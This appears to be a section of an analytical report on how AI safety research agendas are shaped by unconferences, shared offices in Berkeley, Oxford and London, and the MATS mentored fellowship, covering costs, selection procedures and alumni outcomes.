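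Iliad's tracks in 2024 worked much like reserved slots, guaranteeing time for agent foundations however many people came for singular learning theory. But the organisers chose which subjects to protect, so they kept some of the control that an unconference is supposed to give the participants.

### The dispute over quality

Critics worry that an open programme gives weak ideas an audience. Some people who recruit and train AI safety researchers fear that a persuasive but poor proposal could draw newcomers away from better work, especially when people around them are excited about it. In 2022 Linsefors asked one funder, the Centre for Effective Altruism, to support more online unconferences. Its events team refused, partly because it did not "feel confident in the unconference model" and partly because it wanted closer control over any trial of online events.

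Linsefors (2023) published the refusal in *Project Idea* and replied that well-run unconferences are great and that sceptics may have seen bad ones. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who keeps an annotated reading list on unconferences, makes much the same reply to a 2006 article that called them overrated. This defence is hard to test because its supporters can blame any disappointing event on poor organisation.

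Other organisers question whether participants need polished sessions. One recalled learning a lot from a non-expert who had prepared little, because the group was small enough to allow many questions. The organisers of that event also encouraged people to ask basic questions rather than defer to whoever sounded confident, and to leave sessions that were not worth their time. These habits should help participants notice weak arguments, as long as someone in the room knows enough to object. Horizon Omega said it should have invited more senior researchers to VAISU, and some of the 20 people who answered the Melbourne survey wanted more expert facilitation.

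Most organisers control quality through admission. The first *TAISU* required some earlier involvement in AI safety, such as a job, a paper or a sufficiently good blog post. For the second *TAISU*, Linsefors planned to reserve at least half the places for people currently working in the field. *AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025* (2025) warned applicants that entry would be "highly selective". Selection probably raises the level of discussion, but it also lets organisers influence the topics before anyone votes. If they admit only people with a record in AI safety, the proposals will tend to come from existing agendas.

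### Whether the sessions led to research

No AI safety unconference appears to have tracked whether its sessions led to research. Surveys measured whether attendees enjoyed the event, learned something or met someone useful. Lummis reports in a funding appeal that 95 per cent of VAISU respondents found it a net positive, but only 19 people responded, and most of them chose the mildest positive answer. Horizon Omega estimated from the same survey that the event led to between 30 and 100 lasting contacts, but did not check how many of these became collaborations.

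In May 2025 Horizon Omega (2025) advertised a three-day workshop on the limits of controlling AI, planned for that June in Louisville, Kentucky. Ellen's prizewinning session a year earlier was on the same subject and may have encouraged the workshop. But Horizon Omega had run VAISU with AI Safety Camp, which Ellen helps to organise, so it could have come across the subject without that session.

The 2024 Iliad conference, which had about 120 attendees, comes closest to having a record of research output. Its organisers published nine peer-reviewed workshop papers more than eight months after the event. They had expected finding enough submissions to be the hardest part, but it was not. The papers show that people at the conference were doing research, but they could have started it long before they arrived. For 2025, the organisers asked for papers about two months before the conference and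 offered featured talks for those that passed an initial review, so the research in those papers began before the event.

Unconferences could supply better evidence of their effects than most meetings, because voting on sessions can create a comparison group. When slots are scarce, proposals that narrowly get one should be similar in most other ways to those that narrowly miss. An organiser who kept the vote totals could check a year or two later whether the proposals that got a session had led to more papers or collaborations than those that just missed. Melbourne's list could not be used for this comparison, because every proposal with a leader and at least one vote got a room.

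## Shared offices in Berkeley, Oxford and London

A shared office keeps people together for months or years rather than the few days of an unconference, so if alignment researchers resemble other scientists, it should do more to draw their topics together. In August 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley for people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). It closed them in March 2023. The founders then published the messages in which they had explained the decision to their tenants, where they wrote with unusual candour about what a hub can do to the people in it.

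### What the office cost and who used it

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and Ben Pace, who ran the office, started with WeWork coworking rooms because they did not yet know whether people wanted an office. The rooms were ready in three weeks. Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) lists monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, plus about $75,000 a year in staff time, for a total of roughly $116,000 a month. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because the founders kept putting off a long lease. They also rented a second floor for five or six months, and Habryka later put the total for the whole period closer to $3m. Lightcone's money came mostly from Open Philanthropy, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes donations from Jaan Tallinn, and in 2022 from the charitable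 fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

About 100 people had more or less permanent access to the office. Including guests and partygoers, 500 to 600 people used it at some point. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (now FAR.AI), which runs the Alignment Workshops; AI Impacts, which studied how fast AI was progressing and what experts expected of it; and Encultured, a start-up co-founded by Andrew Critch, whom MIRI had recruited through its workshops. Independent researchers also had desks, and MATS fellows came for about two and a half months at a time.

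According to Pace, Lightcone admitted people whose work on existential risk its staff respected, as well as people and organisations in good standing in the surrounding community, for instance because many people read their research or because they had a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. It kept out people who had broken important norms, such as by lying, or whom others would find very unpleasant to work beside. In the last year, Pace chose mainly on the basis of standing in the community.

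That makes it hard to separate the effect of the office from the effect of money. Researchers whose topics had attracted no large grant were less likely to get a desk, so the mix of topics in the building partly reflected what funders had already chosen to support. Pace tried to bring in a wider range of people. For example, he made a point of welcoming the first effective altruist from a country with few connections to the rest of the movement, even when that person's work did not excite him. Habryka, however, remembered feeling pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people. He gave in, and came to think that this was "probably a terrible mistake".

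### Why the founders closed it

The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, having misused billions of dollars of its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Habryka had already written down a long list of doubts that October. He had always assumed that the office was worth running only if the community around it was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and after FTX he no longer trusted the community enough to keep "pouring gas into this existing engine". He also suspected that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had sped up the technology they feared.

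Other complaints bear more directly on research. Many people in alignment had told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley, and that their ideas had improved after they moved away or at least kept a social distance from the core of the community, though he did not know whether the evidence supported this. When a reader asked why this might happen, he pointed to a high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy in the Bay Area. He said people felt they had to adopt certain views and display "good judgement" to get anything done there, and that the pressure grew once FTX's money was gone and grants were scarcer. He feared that by founding the office he had helped entrench this hierarchy.

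Pace saw "pretty little innovation" in the field. It irritated him that people so often framed discussions as a choice between Paul Christiano's views and Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He recalled someone who joined the office to collaborate on a project and said they were looking for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano. When asked which aspects of Yudkowsky they had in mind, the person admitted knowing little about him and said a colleague often used the phrase. An office regular told Pace that it was often impossible to tell whether newcomers were interested in a piece of research or were trying to work out what the community rewarded, because their questions sounded the same either way.

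These reports fit the idea that a hub narrows what people think about, but they are weak evidence for it. People who left Berkeley usually had a reason to leave, and someone unhappy in a place may well think better anywhere else. Habryka was also more likely to hear from people who shared his mood. Concentrated funding could also produce the same pressure without a shared building.

Habryka complained, for example, that the alignment community hardly considered plans to slow AI development or raise human intelligence. But when MIRI, which is also in Berkeley, later turned to policy in 2024, it hoped to halt AI development, so evidently not everyone followed the local consensus. MIRI had its own donors and a long record, though, and a newcomer hoping for a first grant would have found it much harder to ignore the views of those nearby.

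### Few new collaborations

Pace's most specific complaint was that the office had produced few new joint projects, "other than between people who already had a long history". He thought most tenants did not invest much in one another, partly because an office covers only their working lives. He named some exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, which tries to explain how training gives a system its values.

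This is close to what the Jussieu findings would predict for a short-lived hub full of similar people. New collaborations at Jussieu took at least two years to appear, and the gain was clearest among labs with little in common. The Lightcone Offices were open for only 19 months, and many tenants read the same forum and applied to the same funders.

A modest effect would also have been easy to miss. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs, and an increase as large as the one after the Harvard symposium would have meant six more pairs working together. The person running the office might not notice that, particularly if some of them took a year to produce anything. Pace was going by impressions and does not seem to have counted projects. Lightcone had keycard records of who came in each week. Matching these to dated posts and papers could show whether people who overlapped in the office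 later worked together or cited more of the same literature, but nobody appears to have tried.

### What users of the office replied

Some replies on LessWrong defended the office. A MATS fellow who had spent a summer there estimated that talking to so many alignment researchers had at least tripled the speed at which they learned the subject. The fellow had previously had no other alignment people around, so the estimate is relative to isolation, and a cheaper office might have worked as well. It does support the expectation that outsiders gain most from a hub. Learning faster from the people in the building could also lead a newcomer to adopt those people's agenda, though the fellow did not say whether this had happened.

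Before the announcement, Pace had interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each. The interviews made him more hopeful about building something similar again, because he learned of good effects he had not known about. Another reader asked why, if parts of the community were untrustworthy, Lightcone had not admitted better people. Pace answered that he had tried to act as a custodian of the whole community, so he could not choose people by his own taste alone. He compared himself to someone in a large company's recruitment department, who contributes to any harm the company does even if the department itself works well.

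A critic in Europe objected to the cost. The critic assumed that the office had 30 full-time users who would each be a third less productive without it, so it added ten months of work per month. The critic claimed that the same money could pay for 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be doing such work. But this calculation mistook the annual staff cost for a monthly one, which inflated the total to $185,000 a month. At the correct figure, the money would support about 31 people. If all 100 people with regular access counted as full-time users, the office would add about 33 months of work per month, making the two options roughly equal. Neither side had any measurement of the productivity loss, on which the comparison mostly depends.

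The exchange most relevant to research agendas began with a researcher who had worked in the office since shortly after it opened. The researcher thought conversations there had drifted too often to strategy, forecasting and how to grow the field, because these subjects are easier to join in on than technical work. The researcher advised anyone opening a similar space to keep the number of people focused on these subjects very low and to make sure that at least 60 to 70 per cent of users wanted to understand agents, rather than just avoid doom. Another commenter strongly disagreed, saying it would be "quite bad" to lock in a particular way of doing safety research. A third commenter did not object to one small office devoted to agents, provided there were other offices and 10 to 20 per cent of its users worked on strategy.

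Whoever was right, all three assumed that an office's operator can influence what people there talk about by choosing the tenants. Because that influence works through selection, it would be visible in the office's output even if no tenant ever changed their mind.

### Lighthaven and the effect of charging

Lightcone had meanwhile borrowed $16.5m from Tallinn to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley. After renovations costing about $6m, it opened the site as Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings that it mainly rents out by the event. Early list prices for conferences were $100 to $250 per person per day, with large discounts for projects that Lightcone considered good for the world. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events in a year. Tenants have included MATS and the Iliad conferences. Habryka designed the grounds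 around nooks for conversations of two to six people, because a good conversation in an ordinary conference hallway tends to attract a crowd of 20.

A reader later asked why Lightcone regretted its office but was proud of Lighthaven, which seemed like a more expensive version of the same thing. Lightcone replied that only 10 to 20 people worked there permanently, that events brought in people from other communities and, most importantly, that it now charged for the space. Having paying customers had made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". In 2022, for example, Pace spent weeks fitting out the second floor of the old office for MATS fellows and asked for nothing in return, but in 2023 MATS paid well over $100,000 to use two and a half buildings for two months.

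The case for charging for space is plausible. When desks are free, demand exceeds supply, so someone has to turn people away, and everyone has a motive to stay in that person's favour. Charging reduces the number of people who have to be turned away personally. But the only evidence that it worked comes from Lightcone, which changed the size of the resident group and the length of most visits at the same time. Charging also favours groups that already have money. Most alignment programmes pay their rent out of grants, so charging shifts part of the decision about who meets at Lighthaven from Lightcone to funders. Lightcone's judgement still matters because it gives discounts to projects it approves of.

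It matters most for the permanent residents. At the end of 2024 these included John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on a mathematical theory of the concepts that agents form, and Gene Smith, who writes about using genetics to raise human intelligence. Two years earlier, Habryka had complained that the community neglected raising human intelligence and had come to demand machine learning skills from anyone who wanted to contribute. An operator who can house people he thinks others neglect can add some variety to a field, at least on a small scale, although these residents had chosen their subjects before they moved in.

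Lighthaven also depends less on the largest funder than the old office did. Open Philanthropy's main donor stopped supporting Lightcone, which now relies on individual donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and rental income. In 2025 the campus cost about $3.6m, including $1m in loan interest, and earned about $3.2m. Habryka warned that Lightcone would probably close and start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4m for 2026. It has raised about $1.46m, according to its fundraising page.

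### Constellation and FAR Labs

Other organisations in Berkeley continued to run shared offices after Lightcone stopped. The tenants of Lightcone's old office reportedly raised money for a replacement from the same funders within a few weeks. FAR.AI then opened a coworking space, FAR Labs, which takes both short-term visitors and long-term members by application. The closure therefore did little to scatter the group. This makes the Jussieu comparison harder to repeat, because researchers who were separated in March 2023 may have been working near each other again by the summer.

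Constellation is larger. Redwood Research originally set it up and still works there. *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13* mentions over 100 people a week from dozens of organisations, and the more recent *Expression of Interest*, a job notice, mentions over 200. They come from nonprofits, universities, companies and government. Constellation argues for a permanent space because trust and shared understanding take more time to develop than a conference allows. Pace drew nearly the opposite lesson from his experience and wished for "an ongoing festival" of workshops and retreats, with perhaps a small office attached. The Paris evidence favours Constellation's view, at least for new collaborations.

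In 2025 applicants to Constellation's visitors' programme had to plan a stay of three to six months and work full-time on one of its focus areas, according to a notice passed on to doctoral students in USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). On its current *Visiting Fellowship* page, Constellation invites anyone who works full-time on AI safety to apply. It provides fellows with housing, travel, lunch and dinner. Fellows cannot take part remotely and are expected at the centre at least three days a week on average.

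Constellation's understanding of safety limits who fits in its office. It says it wants to reduce the risk of permanent loss of control to AI systems, mass deaths or extinction, and lasting authoritarian rule, so someone who studies bias in hiring software would probably be out of place. The range of work is still wide, and Constellation lists policy memos and scenarios of the future alongside technical research. Everyone who gets its support also gets a place in the office, so there is no comparison group for judging the effect of the office itself. Constellation could create one fairly cheaply by paying a few accepted applicants to stay at home.

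### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

In late 2024 Habryka hoped that Lighthaven would one day house an organisation that deserved to be called "FHI of the West". Nick Bostrom founded the original FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute, as a research centre at the University of Oxford in 2005. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and for years shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so Oxford had a hub well before Lightcone opened one.

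The institute worked on a wider range of subjects than any Berkeley office did in its early years. Its staff wrote about human enhancement, the ethics of very small chances of very large disasters, and what people can infer from their own existence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced general readers to the risks of advanced AI, came out of this setting. Later groups at the institute studied pandemics, the moral status of digital minds and the governance of AI. From 2018 the institute also paid junior researchers on two-year contracts to explore before settling on a subject, which gave them more freedom than a three-month fellowship under a mentor would.

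Some of the Oxford institute's work on AI departed from the common view in Berkeley. Eric Drexler, who spent the last part of his career at the institute, argued in 2019 that very capable AI might arrive as a large collection of specialised services, whereas MIRI's agenda was about a single agent with its own goals. The idea shouldn't be credited to the Oxford office, because Drexler had been thinking about the future of technology since the 1970s and arrived with a reputation and a style of his own. The institute contributed by employing him when few other places would have paid for such work.

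Researchers in the three cities also collaborated on other work. Stuart Armstrong of the institute wrote a 2015 paper on corrigibility with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI. The next year, he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a way to stop a learning system from resisting interruption. Owain Evans and Allan Dafoe helped AI Impacts survey machine learning researchers about when AI would outperform people.

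The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The Oxford hub closed because its host institution lost patience with it, whereas Lightcone's founders shut theirs because they had lost confidence in the people it served. Much of the Oxford staff had already left. The governance group had become an independent organisation in 2021, Dafoe had moved to DeepMind in London, and Evans went on to lead a research group in Berkeley. Work on their topics continued without the shared building, as collaborations in Paris did after labs moved apart, though the Oxford researchers had grants and new employers to support them.

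### London

London's main shared office for alignment, the London Initiative for Safe AI, opened in 2023. Its early tenants included Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. The office has close personal links with Berkeley. MATS's staff page lists Ryan Kidd, who jointly heads the programme, as a co-founder and board member of the London office. Kidd also distributes grants for the funding platform Manifund and advises five other organisations in the field, from Australia to Britain. He says MATS has supported 446 researchers and has offices in both Berkeley and London.

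The UK government's AI Security Institute is also in London but works under quite different conditions. The government set it up with public money in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in February 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, often before the companies release them. Its staff are civil servants whose first job is to tell ministers what the newest systems can do. This duty explains the institute's emphasis on testing better than its location does. Researchers at the nearby London Initiative for Safe AI do not have the same duties or the same access to unreleased models.

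People the institute hired brought several of its agendas with them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, proposed training AI systems through debate while at OpenAI in San Francisco and continued related work at DeepMind. He then brought the subject to the institute, where an alignment team took it up. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, helped start the governance group in Oxford and worked at OpenAI before joining the government. Research on AI control developed mainly at Redwood Research in Berkeley before a team at the institute adopted it.

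### One agenda or several

Research problems could also spread from one city to another without anyone moving. Habryka had complained that many researchers wanted mainly to make alignment look respectable. Rohin Shah replied that this was true of much of his own work at DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and that it was a good thing to do, but he also listed what else its alignment teams had worked on since late 2020. The list included scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, supervising a model through its written reasoning, and "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano's research centre in Berkeley had posed this last problem in 2021 and offered prizes for ideas. One of the entries came from Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar at DeepMind.

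The hubs differ mostly because of who employs and funds their researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute had philosophers because it was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and the government institute in London tests models because ministers want to know about them. Their programmes would probably have been much the same if the two had swapped cities. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Future of Humanity Institute, MATS and the Lightcone Offices, so the same grantmakers influenced who worked on alignment in all three cities.

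Local contact may still have influenced smaller choices, such as which of two interpretability methods a newcomer learned first. Comparing organisations cannot show this because they differ in too many ways. MATS offers a better comparison because it recruits for both Berkeley and London under the same rules. If fellows who had similar applications, and whose mentors worked on similar subjects, moved towards different problems in the two cities, their surroundings would be a likely cause. The same comparison would test the claim by Habryka's acquaintances that people think more independently once they leave Berkeley.

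## Mentored fellowships: MATS and the programmes run by AI companies

The organisers of a mentored fellowship choose mentors, who then pick newcomers to work on the mentors' research agendas. MATS, the largest such programme in AI safety, has published enough about these choices for readers to trace a topic from the people who approve it to the fellow who works on it.

### From one mentor to a hundred

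The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group, ran MATS as a trial in late 2021. The name then stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was the only mentor. According to SERI, in the last phase each participant chose an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, from a list Hubinger had picked, then rewrote and extended it. The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean work that tries to "reason about alignment from first principles" without running experiments. One of SERI's examples was "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others on how a trained system might acquire its own goals and hide them from its trainers.

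Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for this first programme and, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, $1,008,127 for the second. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the second cohort as the first at full scale, with 31 fellows and seven mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists plans for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS, which stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is now an independent nonprofit.

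| Cohort | Applicants | Fellows | Mentors | Research areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (trial) | — | — | 1 | Alignment theory |
| Summer 2022 | — | 31 | 7 | — |
| Winter 2022–23 | — | 58 | 17 | — |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | A third of final projects on evaluations or demonstrations, a fifth on mechanistic interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | Interpretability in 52% of final talks |
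| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 40 | At least four mentors in governance |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 80 | — | Fewer interpretability mentors, relative to those who applied |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | Five tracks |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | — | — | — |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 107 of 126 offers to people who had ticked the empirical track |
| Autumn 2026 | — | — | — | Seven tracks, with biosecurity and founding organisations added |

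A dash marks a missing figure. From summer 2024, the applicant numbers are completed applications, as counted in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Earlier counts may use another definition. MATS gives two different totals for the mentors of winter 2023–24. No single measure covers every cohort, so the last column mixes projects, talks, mentors and offers. It shows roughly where the emphasis lay but cannot support a precise trend.

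The number of fellows per mentor has fallen from more than four in 2022 to just over one. Several mentors often share a stream (a mentor or team with its own topics and fellows), so this fall does not necessarily mean a much wider spread of agendas. In winter 2024–25 the typical fellow shared a mentor or pair of mentors with two others.

### Who chooses the mentors

Until early 2024, MATS's executive team reviewed prospective mentors itself. It asked how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could open up a new approach if the existing ones failed. MATS wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", partly because of its own size. It estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of 60 that leaned towards one style of work could unintentionally change the field's composition.

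By that winter the cohort leaned towards interpretability, and MATS announced that it would reduce interpretability's share and set up an advisory board to help select mentors. In the discussion of its retrospective, somebody cited MATS's impression that fellows would rather continue their current agendas than move to government institutes or organisations that test models. A commenter replied that the fellows' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". The commenter had a point, because MATS had picked the mentors first, and the mentors had then picked fellows who suited their projects.

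MATS next adopted a procedure it calls a "chain of trust", in which staff select advisers, advisers rate mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12, from safety nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organisations. The median mentor application had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to add variety, partly to offset biases it suspected in its panel.

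Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the mentors accepted for that winter than of those who had applied. People working on evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) or on oversight and control made up a larger share. Within a year of deciding that the balance was wrong, a dozen advisers and a few staff had thus changed what newcomers would study. The change was smaller when measured in fellows, because the accepted interpretability mentors had more fellows each.

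MATS at first kept all the advisers' names private, arguing that anonymous reviewers give franker ratings. One reader replied that summary statistics about the panel, such as how many advisers had worked at AI companies, did not let an outsider judge whether to trust it, and that publishing names would help most. MATS later named some of the advisers. Who they are matters for research agendas because people already established in the field decide which agendas count as promising. An unusual proposal needs support from one of them, or has to be among the lower-rated proposals that MATS accepts for variety.

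Funders also influence MATS at several points. The size of a cohort depends on MATS's budget, which MATS says depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that cohort's mentors. Some of the advisers are grantmakers. In 2024, when MATS decided which fellows could stay on after the main programme, it considered whether they had won outside funding. That money typically came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on risks to humanity's future. A topic that funders disliked would have had trouble at each of these steps, regardless of where the fellows worked.

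### What a fellow can choose

The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. Fellows get a stipend, housing, meals and a computing budget. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan their work and deal with obstacles. Halfway through, they traditionally write a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium.

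How much say they have over the topic depends on the stream. Descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* range from almost none to a great deal:

- In a stream that builds tests of defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom".
- A stream on scheming, meaning a model's attempts to deceive the people who train it, also fixes the direction in advance. Its projects have to follow a research programme that the mentors have already published.
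- Two biosecurity mentors offer a short list and discuss it with each fellow.
- At the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, the mentor and fellow settle on a project together, with the centre's research goals as one of the criteria.
- Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude", including over ideas the mentor has not thought of, but can still veto the choice.

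In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows said they had complete creative control. Another quarter worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the remaining half were somewhere in between. The following winter, mentors most commonly "shaped" a fellow's research. These answers describe freedom within a stream, so even a fellow with complete control has joined a stream on the mentor's subject, such as deception.

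The research plan adds some pressure from outside the stream. In winter 2023–24, fellows had to name the danger from AI that motivated their work and explain how their project would reduce it, and ten alumni graded the plans. This usefully makes newcomers justify their topic, but they have to do so in terms that earlier fellows find convincing.

Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, with more independence and less frequent supervision. It typically begins about two weeks after the main programme ends, and roughly 80 per cent of recent applicants were accepted. Extensions are less concentrated in Berkeley. Of the 36 fellows accepted in early 2024, 56 per cent went to the London Initiative for Safe AI and 11 per cent to FAR Labs in Berkeley, while the rest worked remotely.

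### Central review and matching

Applicants used to apply directly to mentors. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent, depending on the mentor. For summer 2025, MATS told candidates that each mentor would review their application independently. MATS centralised part of the review for winter 2025–26 and the entire first stage for summer 2026.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* traces 2,203 people through the summer 2026 round, after removing duplicates. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Scores then cut the pool to 804, who applied to particular streams. The streams ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers. The streams still made the final choice, but mentors no longer saw most of the people who wanted to work with them.

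For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

The technical execution score combined machine learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). Before adding the scores together, MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if adjacent, and by 0.60 if distant.

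If two applicants both have 8 out of 10 for research skills and 7 for everything else, the one who has already worked on the stream's subject scores 7.5 overall and the one from a distant field scores 5.9. Even a 10 for technical execution would raise the second applicant's score only to about 6.95. The multiplier presumably helps mentors find people who can start quickly. It also disadvantages outsiders, who, on the evidence from the Paris laboratories, have the most to gain from joining a hub and are the most likely to bring a new subject into it. MATS did send some applicants below the cut-off forward through separate routes.

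Selection criteria also differed between streams. Interpretability streams put most weight on mathematics and relevant research, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills, so a single score suits some agendas better than others. MATS (2026), an internal analysis of five cohorts, found little sign that central review had produced better fellows. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts with data, including the partly centralised one. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. If such a test favours engineers without finding better researchers, it shifts a cohort towards experimental work for no clear benefit.

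MATS has changed its application procedure again for the cohort that starts in January 2027. According to MATS, applicants first choose among seven tracks. Those on the empirical track take one or two standard assessments of research judgement and coding before they pick streams, while everyone else picks streams straight away. Mentors then interview or test the applicants they like, and a matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

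Matching applicants to streams moves some people away from the topic they wanted. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who had accepted a place for summer 2026, 66 got one of their top three streams, including 40 who got their first choice. Another 24 went to a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 went to one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list.

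MATS holds applicants' rankings of streams, and alumni's later papers are public. Together, these records would allow a better test of mentors' influence than any survey. Suppose two applicants both ranked a stream on control first and one on theory second, and both streams rated them about equally. If the control stream had only one place left, one of them would go to theory. If many such pairs were still working on different subjects two years later, the placement probably caused the difference.

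### What alumni went on to do

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 15 per cent had made none of the types of connection listed in the survey.

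Eighty-two per cent of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, against 72 per cent for mentorship. One wrote that the main benefit was a picture of the field absorbed by "osmosis" from seminars, peers, other mentors and parties, which a mentor could not have sent by email like a list of problems. The remote fellows of winter 2023–24 also reported smaller gains in professional contacts than the others. They had the same kind of mentoring without the shared campus, so comparing the two groups comes close to isolating the effect of place. But there were only five remote fellows, and the finding concerns their contacts rather than their research topics.

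The finding that 78 per cent of respondents stayed in alignment probably overstates the share among all alumni, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. The 46 per cent response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. If none of those who did not respond worked on alignment, the true share was about 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it was about 90 per cent.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows what the same people would have done without MATS. They had applied to an alignment programme and passed a demanding selection, and many had read about the subject for years. When the winter 2023–24 fellows arrived, MATS asked what they would most likely be doing otherwise. Twenty-four per cent said alignment research on their own and 13 per cent said alignment research with a mentor, so more than a third expected to be in the field anyway. Others expected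 to be working at technology companies or taking classes. Seventy-eight per cent of alumni said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and people who enjoyed a programme may be reluctant to say that it made no difference.

The 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 would make a good comparison group. At least one stream had ranked each of them, so mentors considered them suitable, and many probably missed out because a stream was full. MATS could easily follow them. It would need to record which of them got into a later cohort or another fellowship, since rejected applicants often try again.

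In late 2025, 123 alumni from cohorts up to summer 2025 answered a second survey. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its commentary, MATS says that connections and credentials dominate the list, although skill was mentioned most often. It also warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact. MATS now says that 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier fundraising message, Kidd gave a figure of 80 per cent for those who took part before 2025.

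About one in ten MATS alumni has co-founded an organisation or team. MATS lists Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs among them. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and MATS's *Winter 2023* names Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, as a fellow in that cohort. Organisations like these probably affect the field's agenda more than most individual papers do, because they hire people and supervise fellows themselves. Apollo's founders brought a new method to an existing concern, deception by AI models, which Hubinger and his co-authors had treated as a theoretical possibility in "Risks from Learned Optimization".

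### Programmes at and around AI companies

The largest AI companies take part in MATS as hosts. Researchers at Anthropic run a joint stream on subjects that include control, scalable oversight, the internal workings of models, and model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study how the misbehaviour arises. The Anthropic mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows may also pitch their own. Fellows spend about a week trying projects out and submit their preferences, then each works on an assigned project from the second week. Whoever proposed the project is its main mentor and makes the main decisions at each milestone.

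MATS says that fellows in this stream frequently get funding to finish their project, usually become first or joint first author of a paper, and often find long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. MATS supports these newcomers mainly with philanthropic money, while company staff decide most of what they work on. The company gets research help and time to assess possible recruits. Anthropic also influenced admissions in the summer 2026 round by designing a work test that some applicants took.

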